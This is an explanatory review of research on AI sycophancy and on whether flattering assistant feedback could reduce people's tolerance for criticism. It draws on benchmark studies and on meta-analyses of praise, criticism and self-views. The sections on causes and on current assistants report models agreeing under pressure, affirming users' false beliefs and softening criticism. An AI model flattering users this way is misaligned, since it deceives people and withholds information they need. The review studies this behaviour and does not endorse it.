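# Long-run effects of flattering AI feedback on people's tolerance for criticism

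## What would it mean for a flattering assistant to change how people take criticism?

AI sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems, chiefly chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to agree with, praise or validate users more than the facts or the users' own interests warrant. One worry is that people who get steady praise from AI will become less able to take criticism from anyone else. TechCentral.ie covered this worry on 30 March 2026 in *AI flattery undermining our ability to handle criticism, study finds*, a story that the Miami Herald also ran three weeks later.

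The study behind the headline, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), measured how strongly people felt they were in the right about a quarrel and how willing they were to repair it. It did not test their ability to handle criticism. The word "criticism" appears in the news story only in a comment by an outside psychologist, Anat Perry, that people need pushback and criticism from one another to grow morally. People who feel more in the right may well take criticism worse, but that is an inference, and testing it would require more precise terms than a headline's.

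Validation is any response that affirms a person's views, feelings, actions or work, whether or not the person has earned it. It becomes sycophancy only when it goes beyond what the facts or the person's interests support. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, describe a user who insists the earth is flat and whose friends have just humiliated him for it. An assistant can sympathise with him about the humiliation and still tell him the earth is round.

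Disconfirming feedback, ordinarily called criticism, is information that a person's work, belief, action or self-image is worse or less accurate than the person thinks. Whether a comment counts as disconfirming therefore depends on what the person already thinks. For example, "competent but dull" disappoints someone who expected "brilliant" but relieves someone who expected "hopeless".

Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with models giving way on a checkable fact. Twelve dealt with open praise of the user's abilities, character or work, and only one dealt with models lowering standards or adapting feedback in ways that imply the user is competent. The same team surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems,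 but the experts split over whether softened feedback and avoidance of critique count as sycophancy. This disagreement matters here because people who show an assistant their work are likely to get softened feedback.

### Seeking, believing, bearing and using

Tolerance for criticism covers at least four responses, which can change independently. For example, a writer might show every draft to an assistant for a year and hear that nearly all of them are strong. She then sends a manuscript to an editor, who writes a harsh review saying that the opening drags, two of the characters serve the same purpose, and the prose is overwritten.

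Seeking criticism comes before any of this, since she can only react to criticism that reaches her. After a year of quick, pleasant reports, she might never have sent the editor the manuscript, or might have asked only for proofreading. Researchers can measure this by offering people a choice between a lenient reader and a strict one, or by counting how often people ask colleagues for comments. Questionnaires about openness to feedback are easier to run but give weaker evidence, because people who like to think of themselves as open will report that they are.

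A writer believes a review if she accepts it as accurate. She may instead decide that the editor read carelessly or has no feel for the genre. Researchers can measure belief simply by asking people to rate the accuracy of the feedback and the competence of its source. A better method is to ask them to estimate their own standing before and after the feedback, such as the percentage of entrants who wrote a worse story, and record how far the estimate moves. Because editors are sometimes wrong, researchers also need to know how accurate the feedback is, so they can distinguish a writer who rightly rejects an inaccurate review from one who cannot face an accurate one.

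Tolerating criticism also involves bearing it. A writer may feel ashamed or angry after a review, lose an evening to it, or perhaps stop writing for a month. Researchers can measure some of this with mood scales given right after the feedback, physical signs of stress, and the time before the person returns to the task. Tolerance also includes using the criticism. If a reviewer says the opening is too slow, for example, the writer makes it faster in the next draft. Independent readers can check for this by comparing drafts from before and after the review, without knowing which kind of assistant the writer had.

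Measuring only one of these responses can mislead researchers about the others. The writer might believe all of the criticism but feel too discouraged to open the file. Or she might stay calm because she believes none of it, and researchers who measured only her mood would conclude that she tolerates criticism very well.

Suppose a writer would have rated her prose 6 out of 10 at the start of the year, the assistant's praise has since raised her rating to 8, and her editor rates it 5. The gap between her rating and the editor's has grown from one point to three, so the review may hurt more even though she handles a gap of any given size just as she did before. She needs accurate information about her work to correct the inflated rating. If she had instead become less able to hear bad news, she would probably need practice. An experimenter can separate the two effects by setting the criticism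 a fixed distance below each participant's own rating, so that everyone faces the same gap.

### During the chat, after it, and with other people

Talk about flattering AI also tends to run together three claims that need different evidence.

In the most modest sense, flattery changes how a person takes criticism during the conversation. For example, after ten minutes of praise, a writer might dismiss a caution from the assistant itself. A questionnaire given before the chat ends can detect this effect, which may be gone within hours. Cheng and colleagues' results show this immediate kind of effect.

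A stronger claim is that the effect outlasts the conversation, so that a writer still rates her prose more highly a month later without any new praise. Showing this requires a second measurement after a delay. If she uses the assistant every day, what looks like a lasting change may be a short one that each day's praise renews. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to have her stop using the assistant for a while and then measure again.

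Spillover, the claim in the headline, is an effect on how she reacts to feedback from other sources, mainly people. It does not follow from the other two, because she may come to expect encouragement from the assistant and judgement from the editor. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to expect spillover. Flattery between people often has witnesses, who may laugh at it, while flattery from a chatbot is usually private and mainly affects how the user sees herself. She would still have that changed view of herself when the editor criticised her work. The paper also suggests that constant validation may weaken resilience, but it is theoretical and reports no experiment on this.

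For a flattering assistant to change how people take criticism in the long run, its effect would have to last for months or years and carry over to criticism from other sources. Flattery could in principle lower people's tolerance for criticism or raise it, since a writer who feels secure might find a harsh review easier to hear.

Comparing heavy users of flattering assistants with everyone else would provide only weak evidence that the assistants change how people take criticism, because people who already dislike criticism may be the ones who choose them. Random assignment addresses this problem because chance decides who gets a flattering assistant and who gets a candid one, so the groups should have no other systematic differences. Preregistration means publicly recording the hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it hard for researchers to measure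 twenty outcomes and report only the one that showed an effect.

To express the size of a difference on a common scale, researchers often use the effect size d, the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores):

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose writers with a candid assistant rate a harsh review 4.6 out of 7 for accuracy, flattered writers rate it 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.2. The difference is half a standard deviation, so the effect size, d, is 0.5, which is conventionally called medium; 0.2 is called small. If the ratings are bell-shaped, a d of 0.5 means that a random writer from the candid group would rate the review higher than a random writer from the flattered group about 64% of the time. At 0.2 the figure is about 56%, close to the 50% expected if the groups didn't differ.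 Researchers use meta-analysis to combine the effect sizes of many studies of the same question into a weighted average and to look for reasons why they differ. If all of those studies lasted an hour, the average estimates only the effect over an hour.

### Why assistants flatter

The usual explanation for why assistants flatter is that they are trained on human approval. Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers show people pairs of its answers, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind. If the raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

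Studies from the autumn of 2026 suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three collections of such human choices. Preferred answers were more often the more agreeable ones, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three small open models through their training. Before preference training, the models went through instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. By the end of that stage, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy that they showed after preference training.

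Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints, or saved stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected, while every model with further training did so. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found a good deal of this behaviour even in models without further training. Both teams, however, found it by the time a model had learned to act as an assistant, before any training on human preferences.

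Friendliness adds to the problem. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Information about the user may add to the problem too. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. An assistant with a year of the writer's history on file is in a similar position.

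### How sycophantic current assistants are

In the newest broad measurement, from September 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues had a simulated user press eight models in 390 scenarios built to provoke sycophancy, with five messages from each side. An automated judge marked each transcript. Grok 4.6 failed least often, in 26.2% of conversations, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed in 42.3%, GLM 5.3 in 55.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. About a third of the failures were severe. The most common failure was giving in to pressure. In 16% of conversations, on average, the model gave more praise or blame than the evidence supported. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them.

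Those figures come from a stress test. The team chose the scenarios partly because a model had failed them, and ordinary conversations are gentler. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was grading its own product with its own model, and the sample covered requests for advice about personal life, which leaves out most requests to read a draft. The paper describes one user who wanted praise for a piece of writing and then an estimate of their intelligence based on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, and a later model, Mythos Preview, declined to make the estimate.

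How people reach a model also matters. Most researchers test models through the developer interface, while the public uses the apps. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, presented the same personal quarrels to somewhat older models through both routes and scored the answers on four kinds of sycophancy, including softened criticism.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, consumer app | Sycophantic answers, developer access |
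|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

DeepSeek is the exception overall, but on softened criticism alone, the app was worse for all four, by 31 percentage points for Claude. The absolute levels mean little outside the test that produced them. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at nearly 64% in its app here, but it was the least sycophantic of ten models in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026).

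Instructions can change the sycophancy rate more than the choice of model does. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Experimenters can therefore use the same model to give one group a flatterer and another a critic. But the accuracy instruction also made the models colder. In a separate set of conversations that tested for appropriate sympathy, Gemini's failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A researcher who compared a flattering assistant with this one would be changing both honesty and kindness, and could not tell which had affected a writer's reaction to her editor. A longer instruction to be both accurate and proportionately warm cut Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9% without making it colder, which allows a fairer comparison.

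## What do the meta-analyses of feedback say about praise and criticism?

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists believed that almost any feedback improves performance. They reasoned from Edward Thorndike's 1913 law of effect that praise rewards correct behaviour and criticism punishes mistakes, so both should help people learn. In 1956, R. B. Ammons reviewed fifty years of research and reached a similar conclusion.

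Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), argued that this confidence came from a selective reading of the evidence. For example, Ammons cited Pressey's finding that students usually learned more when a machine scored their multiple-choice answers immediately, but left out his report that the machine made some learning worse, including that of Russian vocabulary. Ammons also treated the fact that people often like receiving feedback as evidence that it improves their performance. But people can enjoy comments on their work, including comments from a chatbot, and learn nothing from them.

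*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) is a meta-analysis of 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. Each effect size compared people who received feedback with people who did not. A feedback intervention is information about someone's performance on a task that comes from an outside agent, such as a grade or a manager's appraisal. An AI assistant's comments on a draft would also count. On average, feedback improved performance by d = 0.41. If scores are bell-shaped, a typical person with feedback did better than about 66% of the people without it.

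More than a third of the effects were negative, meaning that people who received feedback did worse. Some of these results were probably due to chance, since small studies are noisy, but Kluger and DeNisi concluded that feedback can impair performance in some circumstances. On average, they found no difference between telling people about their successes and telling them about their failures, so their data do not show that criticism works better than praise.

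### Attention to the task and attention to the self

Kluger and DeNisi explain these mixed results with feedback intervention theory, which starts from the idea that people compare feedback with a goal or standard and act when they notice a gap. Suppose the writer with the flattering assistant wants to finish a publishable novel, and her editor tells her that the opening drags. She now sees a gap between her draft and her goal, which gives her a reason to revise.

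But she cannot attend to every gap at once. She may also be behind on a deadline and unsure whether she has any talent. According to the theory, only the gaps she attends to affect what she does next.

Feedback changes behaviour by redirecting attention. It can draw a writer's attention to the details of the task (which sentences to cut), to her motivation for it (whether the draft is good enough or needs another month), or to herself (whether she is a real writer). The theory predicts that feedback will help less the more it draws attention from the task to the self.

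Thinking about oneself takes up mental capacity that the task needs and stirs up feelings that can interfere with the work. This is more likely to be a problem on demanding tasks. Easy tasks leave capacity to spare, so attention to the self may do no harm and may even help, much as an audience can help people do simple things better. Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback helped more on simple and familiar tasks, and they note the irony that the people who probably need feedback most get the least from it.

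On this account, praise such as "you have a real gift" and destructive criticism such as "you have no gift" can both distract a writer from her slow opening.

The two remarks feel very different. In earlier experiments, Kluger and others had found that feedback became steadily more pleasant as it rose from below a person's standard to above it, while arousal grew with the size of the gap in either direction. A writer who expected 6 out of 10 would be much happier to hear 9 than 3, but the two scores might leave her about equally worked up. Kluger and DeNisi suggested that the two reactions together could explain why good and bad news had similar average effects on performance. They offered this as an initial explanation that still needed testing.

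### Which feedback went with better performance

Researchers call a feature that changes the size of an effect a moderator. Several of the moderators in the 1996 meta-analysis fit the theory.

| Feature | Average d with the feature | Average d for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback included praise | 0.09 | 0.34 without praise |
| Feedback was discouraging | −0.14 | 0.33 when it was not |
| High threat to self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 with low threat |
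| Feedback gave the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 without it |
| Feedback came from a computer | 0.41 | 0.23 from other sources |

Feedback that included praise had about a quarter of the benefit of feedback without it. Its average effect was still slightly above zero, so people who were praised did no worse than people who got no feedback. Discouraging feedback was the only kind in the table that left people worse off than no feedback, so these figures give little support for being harsh.

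Praise and discouragement both stand out even though news of success and news of failure had similar effects. Both findings can hold because a result differs from a comment on it. A teacher can write "four out of ten correct" without discouraging the student, or "nine out of ten correct" without praising them.

The table compares different studies, which limits the conclusions it can support. Studies were not randomly assigned to use praise, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as using harder tasks or giving praise in place of the correct answer. If praise replaced the correct answer, part of the difference between 0.09 and 0.34 would come from the missing answer rather than the praise. Experiments that randomly assign children to different kinds of praise avoid this problem, but each covers a much narrower range of situations.

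An assistant can comment on every paragraph, while an editor might send one letter, so it matters whether frequent feedback works better than occasional feedback. The 1996 results are hard to interpret on this point because Kluger and DeNisi describe frequent feedback as more effective, but the averages for the most and least frequent quarters of the data seem to favor less frequent feedback. Neither the description nor the averages give a firm basis for predicting what happens when someone gets feedback twenty times a day.

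Kluger and DeNisi advised combining feedback with goals people have already set, since this is likely to keep their attention on the task. For example, a writer could decide that the central conflict should appear by page five and ask the assistant whether it does. The answer may disappoint her, but it isn't a judgment of her talent.

### Feedback with more information in it

*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 994 effect sizes from 435 studies of feedback in education, with more than 61,000 participants. It includes many of the educational studies that Kluger and DeNisi used, so the two meta-analyses are not independent.

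Wisniewski and colleagues first found an average effect of d = 0.55, with 17% of the effects negative. After they removed 35 extreme values, the average fell to 0.48. Some of the extreme values were hard to believe. For instance, an earlier meta-analysis of music as a reward for learning had reported an effect of 11.98 for one small study, and the team could not work out how its author had calculated that number.

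Even 0.48 may be too high. The average effect was 0.49 in journal articles but 0.36 in dissertations, which suggests that studies with weak or negative results were less likely to be published in journals. Studies that compared two groups averaged 0.42, while those that measured the same students before and after feedback averaged 0.63. Students can improve over a term for reasons unrelated to feedback, so 0.42 is more trustworthy.

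The type of feedback made a large difference. Wisniewski and colleagues used three categories, which they defined by content:

- Reinforcement or punishment attaches a pleasant or unpleasant consequence to what a student does and carries very little information.
- Corrective feedback tells students whether they were right and usually what the correct answer was, or how well they carried out a skill.
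- High-information feedback adds guidance on how students can monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation as they work.

A newer meta-analysis of digital learning, by Cai and colleagues (2023), found a roughly similar pattern. Clearing House Unterricht, a research-summary service at the Technical University of Munich, lists the results in *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026). Cai and colleagues reported g, a version of d that corrects for small samples.

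| Meta-analysis | Type of feedback | Average effect | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisniewski and colleagues | Reinforcement or punishment | 0.24 | 39 effects |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | Corrective | 0.46 | 238 effects |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | High-information | 0.99 | 42 effects |
| Cai and colleagues | Right or wrong | 0.23 | 7 studies |
| Cai and colleagues | Correct solution | 0.36 | 12 studies |
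| Cai and colleagues | Explanation | 0.69 | 14 studies |
| Cai and colleagues | Metacognitive (about how one learns) | 0.52 | 7 studies |

In both meta-analyses, students gained least from feedback that gave them little information. The results don't match fully, because metacognitive feedback did somewhat worse than plain explanation in Cai and colleagues' data, but seven studies are too few to establish which of these top two types works better.

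The category behind the 0.24 combines pleasant consequences, which can include praise, with punishments, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of praise. Hearing "well done" and losing a privilege might have quite different effects that average out to 0.24. Only about a third of the effects in the meta-analysis went into any of the three categories, and the studies are old, with a median publication year of 1985.

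The results for motivation are more informative about empty feedback. Effects on outcomes such as interest, persistence and confidence averaged 0.33, compared with 0.51 for learning and test performance. Of the motivation effects, 21% were negative, and rewards or punishments accounted for 86% of those. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that uninformative feedback can weaken motivation, though feedback in general does not.

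An assistant's reply to a draft rarely fits into one category. It might call the opening gripping, then point out that the second paragraph repeats the first and offer a shorter version. If the praise is added to the explanation, the writer still has everything she needs to improve, and the main risk is that the compliment distracts her. If the assistant doesn't mention the repetition because it wants to keep her happy, she loses that information. The evidence that missing information harms people is much stronger than the evidence that an added compliment does, so softened criticism is more worrying than added praise. Klem and Peters found softened criticism to be more common in the consumer apps they tested than through developer access.

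### What criticism does to motivation

Feedback can affect motivation as well as performance, and someone who writes a better second draft may still hate writing it. *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation* (Fong, Patall and colleagues, 2018) examined 78 studies from 1972 to 2016. Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable. Researchers usually measured it by asking people how much they had enjoyed a task, or by leaving them alone with it and timing how long they chose to continue.

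On average, criticism did not reduce people's intrinsic motivation to continue compared with neutral feedback or none. The average difference across 45 samples was −0.06, indistinguishable from zero. But criticism did lower motivation compared with positive feedback, by an average of 0.36 across 100 samples.

A few studies measured motivation before and after the feedback, with less reassuring results. In four of them, motivation fell by about 0.4 after criticism and rose by about 0.4 after praise. In three studies with a neutral or no-feedback group, that group barely changed, while the criticised group again lost about 0.4. Fong and colleagues warn that these few studies may not represent the rest. The near-zero average also combines published studies, in which motivation was 0.23 higher after criticism than after neutral or no feedback, with unpublished ones, in which it was 0.24 lower.

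The way people delivered the criticism mattered a good deal. In seven samples, researchers compared criticism with and without instructions for improving. For example, one experimenter told some participants only that they had done poorly at a word puzzle, and added for others that they could also look for words running diagonally upwards. The instructions raised intrinsic motivation by 0.95 on average, a very large effect, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.58. In four other samples, researchers explained that they were giving criticism because they had high standards and believed the person could meet them. This raised motivation by 0.44 compared with criticism without that reassurance.

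Fong and colleagues were surprised to find that criticism was also less demotivating in person. Face-to-face criticism had about the same effect on motivation as neutral or no feedback, but criticism given in writing, on a screen or in a recording lowered motivation by 0.49. This may be because people find it easier to believe that someone in the room means well. However, only eight samples used these indirect forms, and the difference between in-person and indirect criticism disappeared when each was compared with praise.

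These studies resemble AI sycophancy because in all of them the experimenters gave bogus feedback, praising or criticising people regardless of how well they had done. Many participants must therefore have received praise they had not earned. People who heard criticism rated their own competence one standard deviation lower than people who heard praise. Criticism and praise probably both contributed to this difference, but it shows that a single invented comment can strongly affect how people see their own ability.

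The experiments were laboratory studies in which participants nearly always received feedback only once, straight after the task. Researchers compared people who had just heard praise with people who had just heard criticism. To learn how praise affects tolerance for criticism, they would have had to praise people first, criticise them later, and compare their reactions to the criticism with those of people who had received no praise.

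### Feedback from computers and AI

The advantage of computer feedback in the 1996 meta-analysis, where its effect was 0.41, may not extend to chatbots, because the computers dated from the 1980s and early 1990s. They typically marked answers or displayed scores, which gave people little reason to wonder whether they were being judged personally. A current assistant writes fluent prose, often addresses the user warmly, and may comment on the user's talent as well as the writing. In terms of feedback intervention theory, it can direct attention to the self in a way that the older programs could not.

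Fong and colleagues' finding about indirect criticism and the older result could both be true, although they appear to conflict. The 1996 figure concerns performance and the later one concerns motivation, so someone could learn more from a computer's corrections and still feel less motivated to continue.

*How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (2025) combined 41 studies of AI feedback, with 4,813 students. The difference in learning performance between students with AI feedback and students with human feedback was g = 0.25, but the confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.60, so the data are compatible with no difference, a small one in one direction or a fairly large one in the other. The human feedback came from teachers or fellow students, so the result bears on whether AI can stand in for them, not on whether a flattering AI is worse than a candid one.

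Even that result needs caution, because *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* re-examined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias, along with extreme differences between studies. Many of the large benefits that education researchers have reported for AI may therefore be exaggerated.

*When technological momentum overshadows pedagogical alignment* reviewed 103 studies of AI feedback in higher education from 2020 to 2025. Students often liked the feedback, but researchers mostly judged its quality indirectly, through brief interventions and measures of students' perceptions. This repeats the mistake that Kluger and DeNisi found in Ammons's review. The mistake is more serious with sycophantic systems, since students may like the feedback because it flatters them. Students' emotional reactions have received less attention. *Human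 and AI generated feedback in higher education* notes that few studies have directly compared these reactions to feedback from ChatGPT and from professors.

### From learning to tolerance for criticism

None of these meta-analyses measured whether earlier praise affects how well people tolerate later criticism. Some of their outcomes are related to tolerance, since better performance after feedback suggests that people used it, and willingness to return to a task after criticism partly involves tolerating it. But each study measured the response to the feedback it had just given. If a teacher's praise on Monday changed how a student took another teacher's criticism on Friday, these studies would not have detected it.

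Feedback intervention theory suggests one way this could happen. If an assistant keeps telling the writer that she is talented, she may get into the habit of treating comments on her drafts as comments on herself. Her editor's remark about the slow opening would then make her think about her talent, leaving less attention for the opening. However, Kluger and DeNisi described how feedback affects attention at the time, not habits that build up over a year. Their theory is equally consistent with the editor's specific, practical comments bringing the writer's attention straight back to the page, whatever the assistant had told her.

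The meta-analyses give better support to the prediction that a writer whose assistant mostly praises her will improve less over a year than one whose assistant explains what is wrong and how to fix it, though she may enjoy writing at least as much. This prediction extends results from short studies to a much longer period, but it relies on the most consistent finding in the field, that people gain more from more informative feedback. Her slower progress would also widen any gap the praise had opened between her rating of her work and her editor's.

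## Do people want praise, or agreement with how they already see themselves?

A year of praise from an assistant can raise a writer's opinion of her work only if she believes at least some of it. Psychologists have two main theories about when people welcome praise. According to self-enhancement theory, everyone wants to see themselves in a good light, so everyone should welcome praise. According to self-verification theory, which William Swann set out in 1983, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even if they think badly of themselves.

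Self-views are lasting beliefs about oneself, such as "I write badly". People form these beliefs largely by noticing how others treat them. Swann argues that people then come to depend on their self-views, because stable ones help them predict how others will behave and decide how to act. If he is right, a writer who is sure she can't write dialogue will be unsettled by praise for it and reassured to hear that it needs work.

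Both theories predict that people with positive self-views will welcome praise, since it flatters them and confirms what they think of themselves. The theories disagree about people with negative self-views, because praise flatters them but contradicts what they think of themselves.

### How researchers separate the two motives

Researchers measure people's self-views, show them praise and criticism, and compare the reactions. Suppose writers rate the accuracy of comments on their work from 0 to 10, with these invented results:

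| | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Writers with a positive self-view | 8 | 4 |
| Writers with a negative self-view | 6 | 5 |

Self-enhancement appears as a main effect, an overall difference between praise and criticism. Across the two groups, praise averages 7 and criticism 4.5:

main effect = 7 − 4.5 = 2.5

Self-verification appears as an interaction, which means that the preference for praise depends on the self-view:

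interaction = (8 − 4) − (6 − 5) = 3

Both motives affect the ratings in this example. The writers with negative self-views still rate praise as more accurate than criticism, but by only one point instead of four. This smaller gap counts as self-verification, so evidence for the theory doesn't always mean that people with negative self-views prefer criticism.

Researchers who don't measure self-views can easily mistake one motive for the other. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, estimate that about 70% of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views. Suppose people wanted only feedback that matched their self-views (self-verification), so that this 70% rated praise four points above criticism and everyone else did the reverse. The sample would still favour praise by an average of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6 points, which could look like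 a universal preference for praise.

Experiments with AI have the same problem. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated their likelihood of using an AI model again for similar questions 13% higher if the model had been sycophantic. We can't tell from that average whether people who think poorly of themselves liked the model as much as everyone else did.

*Do people want to be flattered or understood?* (Seih, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2013) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 108 Americans and 108 Indians imagined that other people had written short evaluations of their social skills. On average, participants rated the favourable evaluations as more accurate, but those with negative self-views rated the unfavourable ones as more accurate. In the second, American and Taiwanese students believed that the evaluations were real, and the evaluators gave scores instead of written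 comments. Even Americans with negative self-views leaned strongly towards the favourable evaluation. Self-views still affected how far students in both countries leaned that way, but the form of the feedback affected whether people with low self-views sided with their critics.

### Enjoying praise and believing it

Kwang and Swann combined the studies that could test both motives, the desire for praise and the desire for agreement with how people already see themselves. They measured each effect as a correlation, r, where 0 means no relationship, 0.1 is usually called small and 0.3 medium.

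| Type of response | Self-enhancement | Self-verification | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as judging feedback accurate | 0.18 | 0.30 | 38 |
| Emotional, such as mood after feedback | 0.29 | 0.13 | 25 |
| Behavioural: disputing the feedback | 0.00 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Seeking feedback | 0.22 | 0.25 | 19 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 0.31 | 0.08 | 10 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 0.05 | 0.19 | 5 |

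The evidence supports the common claim that praise makes nearly everyone feel better. The claim that people believe praise only if it fits their self-view is somewhat too strong. People with low self-views believe praise less than others do, but people in general also tend to find praise more accurate than criticism. In studies of perceived accuracy alone, self-enhancement (favoring praise) and self-verification (favoring feedback that fits one's self-view) were nearly tied, at 0.31 and 0.33. Much of self-verification's lead in the cognitive studies came from a different measure, whether people attributed their successes and failures to themselves or to circumstances.

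The statistical tests also make some of the differences look firmer than they are. Kwang and Swann treated each of several thousand participants as a separate comparison of the two motives, although each study provided only one. In a rough recalculation that counts each study once, the differences for emotions and relationship quality remain clear, but those for cognitive responses and feedback seeking are small enough to be chance. The behavioural result comes from 24 people, so it is weak evidence.

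In feedback seeking, people's choices differed from their stated preferences. Self-enhancement was stronger when people rated how much they would like to read each kind of feedback (0.41 against 0.27), but self-verification was stronger when they had to choose which feedback to see (0.32 against 0.18). This is another reason to let flattered writers choose a reader instead of relying on a questionnaire.

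Swann argues that people can enjoy praise without believing it because they can tell at once that a comment is favourable, but need longer to compare it with their self-view and decide whether it is true. In *The Saboteur Within*, Ashokkumar and Swann describe a study in which people thought aloud while choosing between a favourable and an unfavourable evaluator. Those with negative self-views were at first drawn to the favourable one, then began to doubt the praise, and tended to choose the unfavourable one. In other experiments, people with negative self-views chose the favourable evaluator if they had to decide quickly or keep a phone number in mind.

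### When criticism might mean rejection

The last two rows of the table concern couples. While dating, people were happier with partners who thought highly of them, whatever they thought of themselves. In marriages, people tended to be closer to spouses who saw them as they saw themselves. Kwang and Swann attribute this difference to the risk of rejection. Criticism from someone you have been dating for two months may mean the relationship is about to end, while a spouse of ten years can call you disorganised without putting the marriage at risk.

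The explanation also covers an experiment they left out of their averages. Its participants had reason to think an unfavourable evaluator would reject them. Self-verification disappeared, and people strongly preferred the favourable evaluator, even if they had negative self-views.

However, Kwang and Swann sorted the studies into high and low risk with this explanation in mind. They counted some marriage studies as high risk because the spouses had rated each other's warmth or overall worth, and they split two studies, putting ratings of overall worth in one group and ratings of specific traits in the other. These decisions are reasonable, but a stronger test would sort new studies before anyone knew the results.

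### What happens in the body

The emotional results rely mostly on self-reports, and people may report what they think they ought to feel. Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues (2013), in *Consistency Over Flattery*, therefore also measured reactions that are harder to control. They put 151 students at Berkeley and Harvard through a mock job interview and randomly assigned each one to positive or negative feedback. Two interviewers either smiled and nodded or frowned and shook their heads during the student's speech, then interrupted after about a minute and a half to say that it was clear or that it could be much clearer.

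Students said they felt worse after criticism than after praise, and self-esteem made no difference to this. But during the questions that followed criticism, blood pressure rose more in students with higher self-esteem. Students with low self-esteem had slightly larger rises after praise than after criticism, although this difference was only marginally significant. In the Berkeley videos, students with high self-esteem looked more unhappy after criticism than after praise, while the faces and posture of those with low self-esteem differed little between the two.

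The Harvard students then made collages, which six professional artists rated for creativity. Students with low self-esteem made more creative collages after criticism than after praise. Those with high self-esteem showed the opposite pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ayduk and colleagues suggest that people spend effort dealing with feedback that contradicts their self-view, which leaves less for the next task.

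The researchers measured the students' self-esteem but did not raise it, so people with high self-esteem could have differed in other ways. The results therefore can't establish that praise that raises a writer's self-view will make later criticism harder on her body as well as her mood. The collage result also comes from only 68 people. Ashokkumar and Swann later described low-self-esteem participants as "threatened" by praise and "galvanized" by criticism, which is more than the experiment can support. Blood pressure rises for many reasons, and Ayduk and colleagues caution that it reflects thoughts as well as emotions.

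### Do people want criticism, or do they merely believe it?

Kwang and Swann wrote partly to rebut the idea that self-enhancement overrides other motives, and named Constantine Sedikides and Aiden Gregg as proponents. In *Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides and Gregg (2008) call the motive a fundamental part of human nature and compare it to hunger. They describe drivers in hospital after causing accidents who still thought they drove no worse than other people, and students who remembered their test scores as higher than they were. But they decline to say whether self-enhancement is stronger than other motives. They also stress that people can flatter themselves only as far as the facts allow. People rate themselves above average on vague traits such as being idealistic, but not on well-defined ones such as being punctual. Being a good writer is a vague trait, so an AI assistant has plenty of room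 to flatter people about it.

Their main objection concerns what self-verification research has shown. Gregg (2009), in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?*, accepts that people with negative self-views often choose criticism, but denies that they want it. In his example, a duckling who believes it is ugly can spend time with a duck who thinks it beautiful or one who thinks it ugly. The duckling would love to be beautiful, but it is convinced that the admirer is wrong, so only the critic seems to be telling the truth. On this account, people choose criticism because they find it credible, and no special motive to protect an identity is needed to explain the choice.

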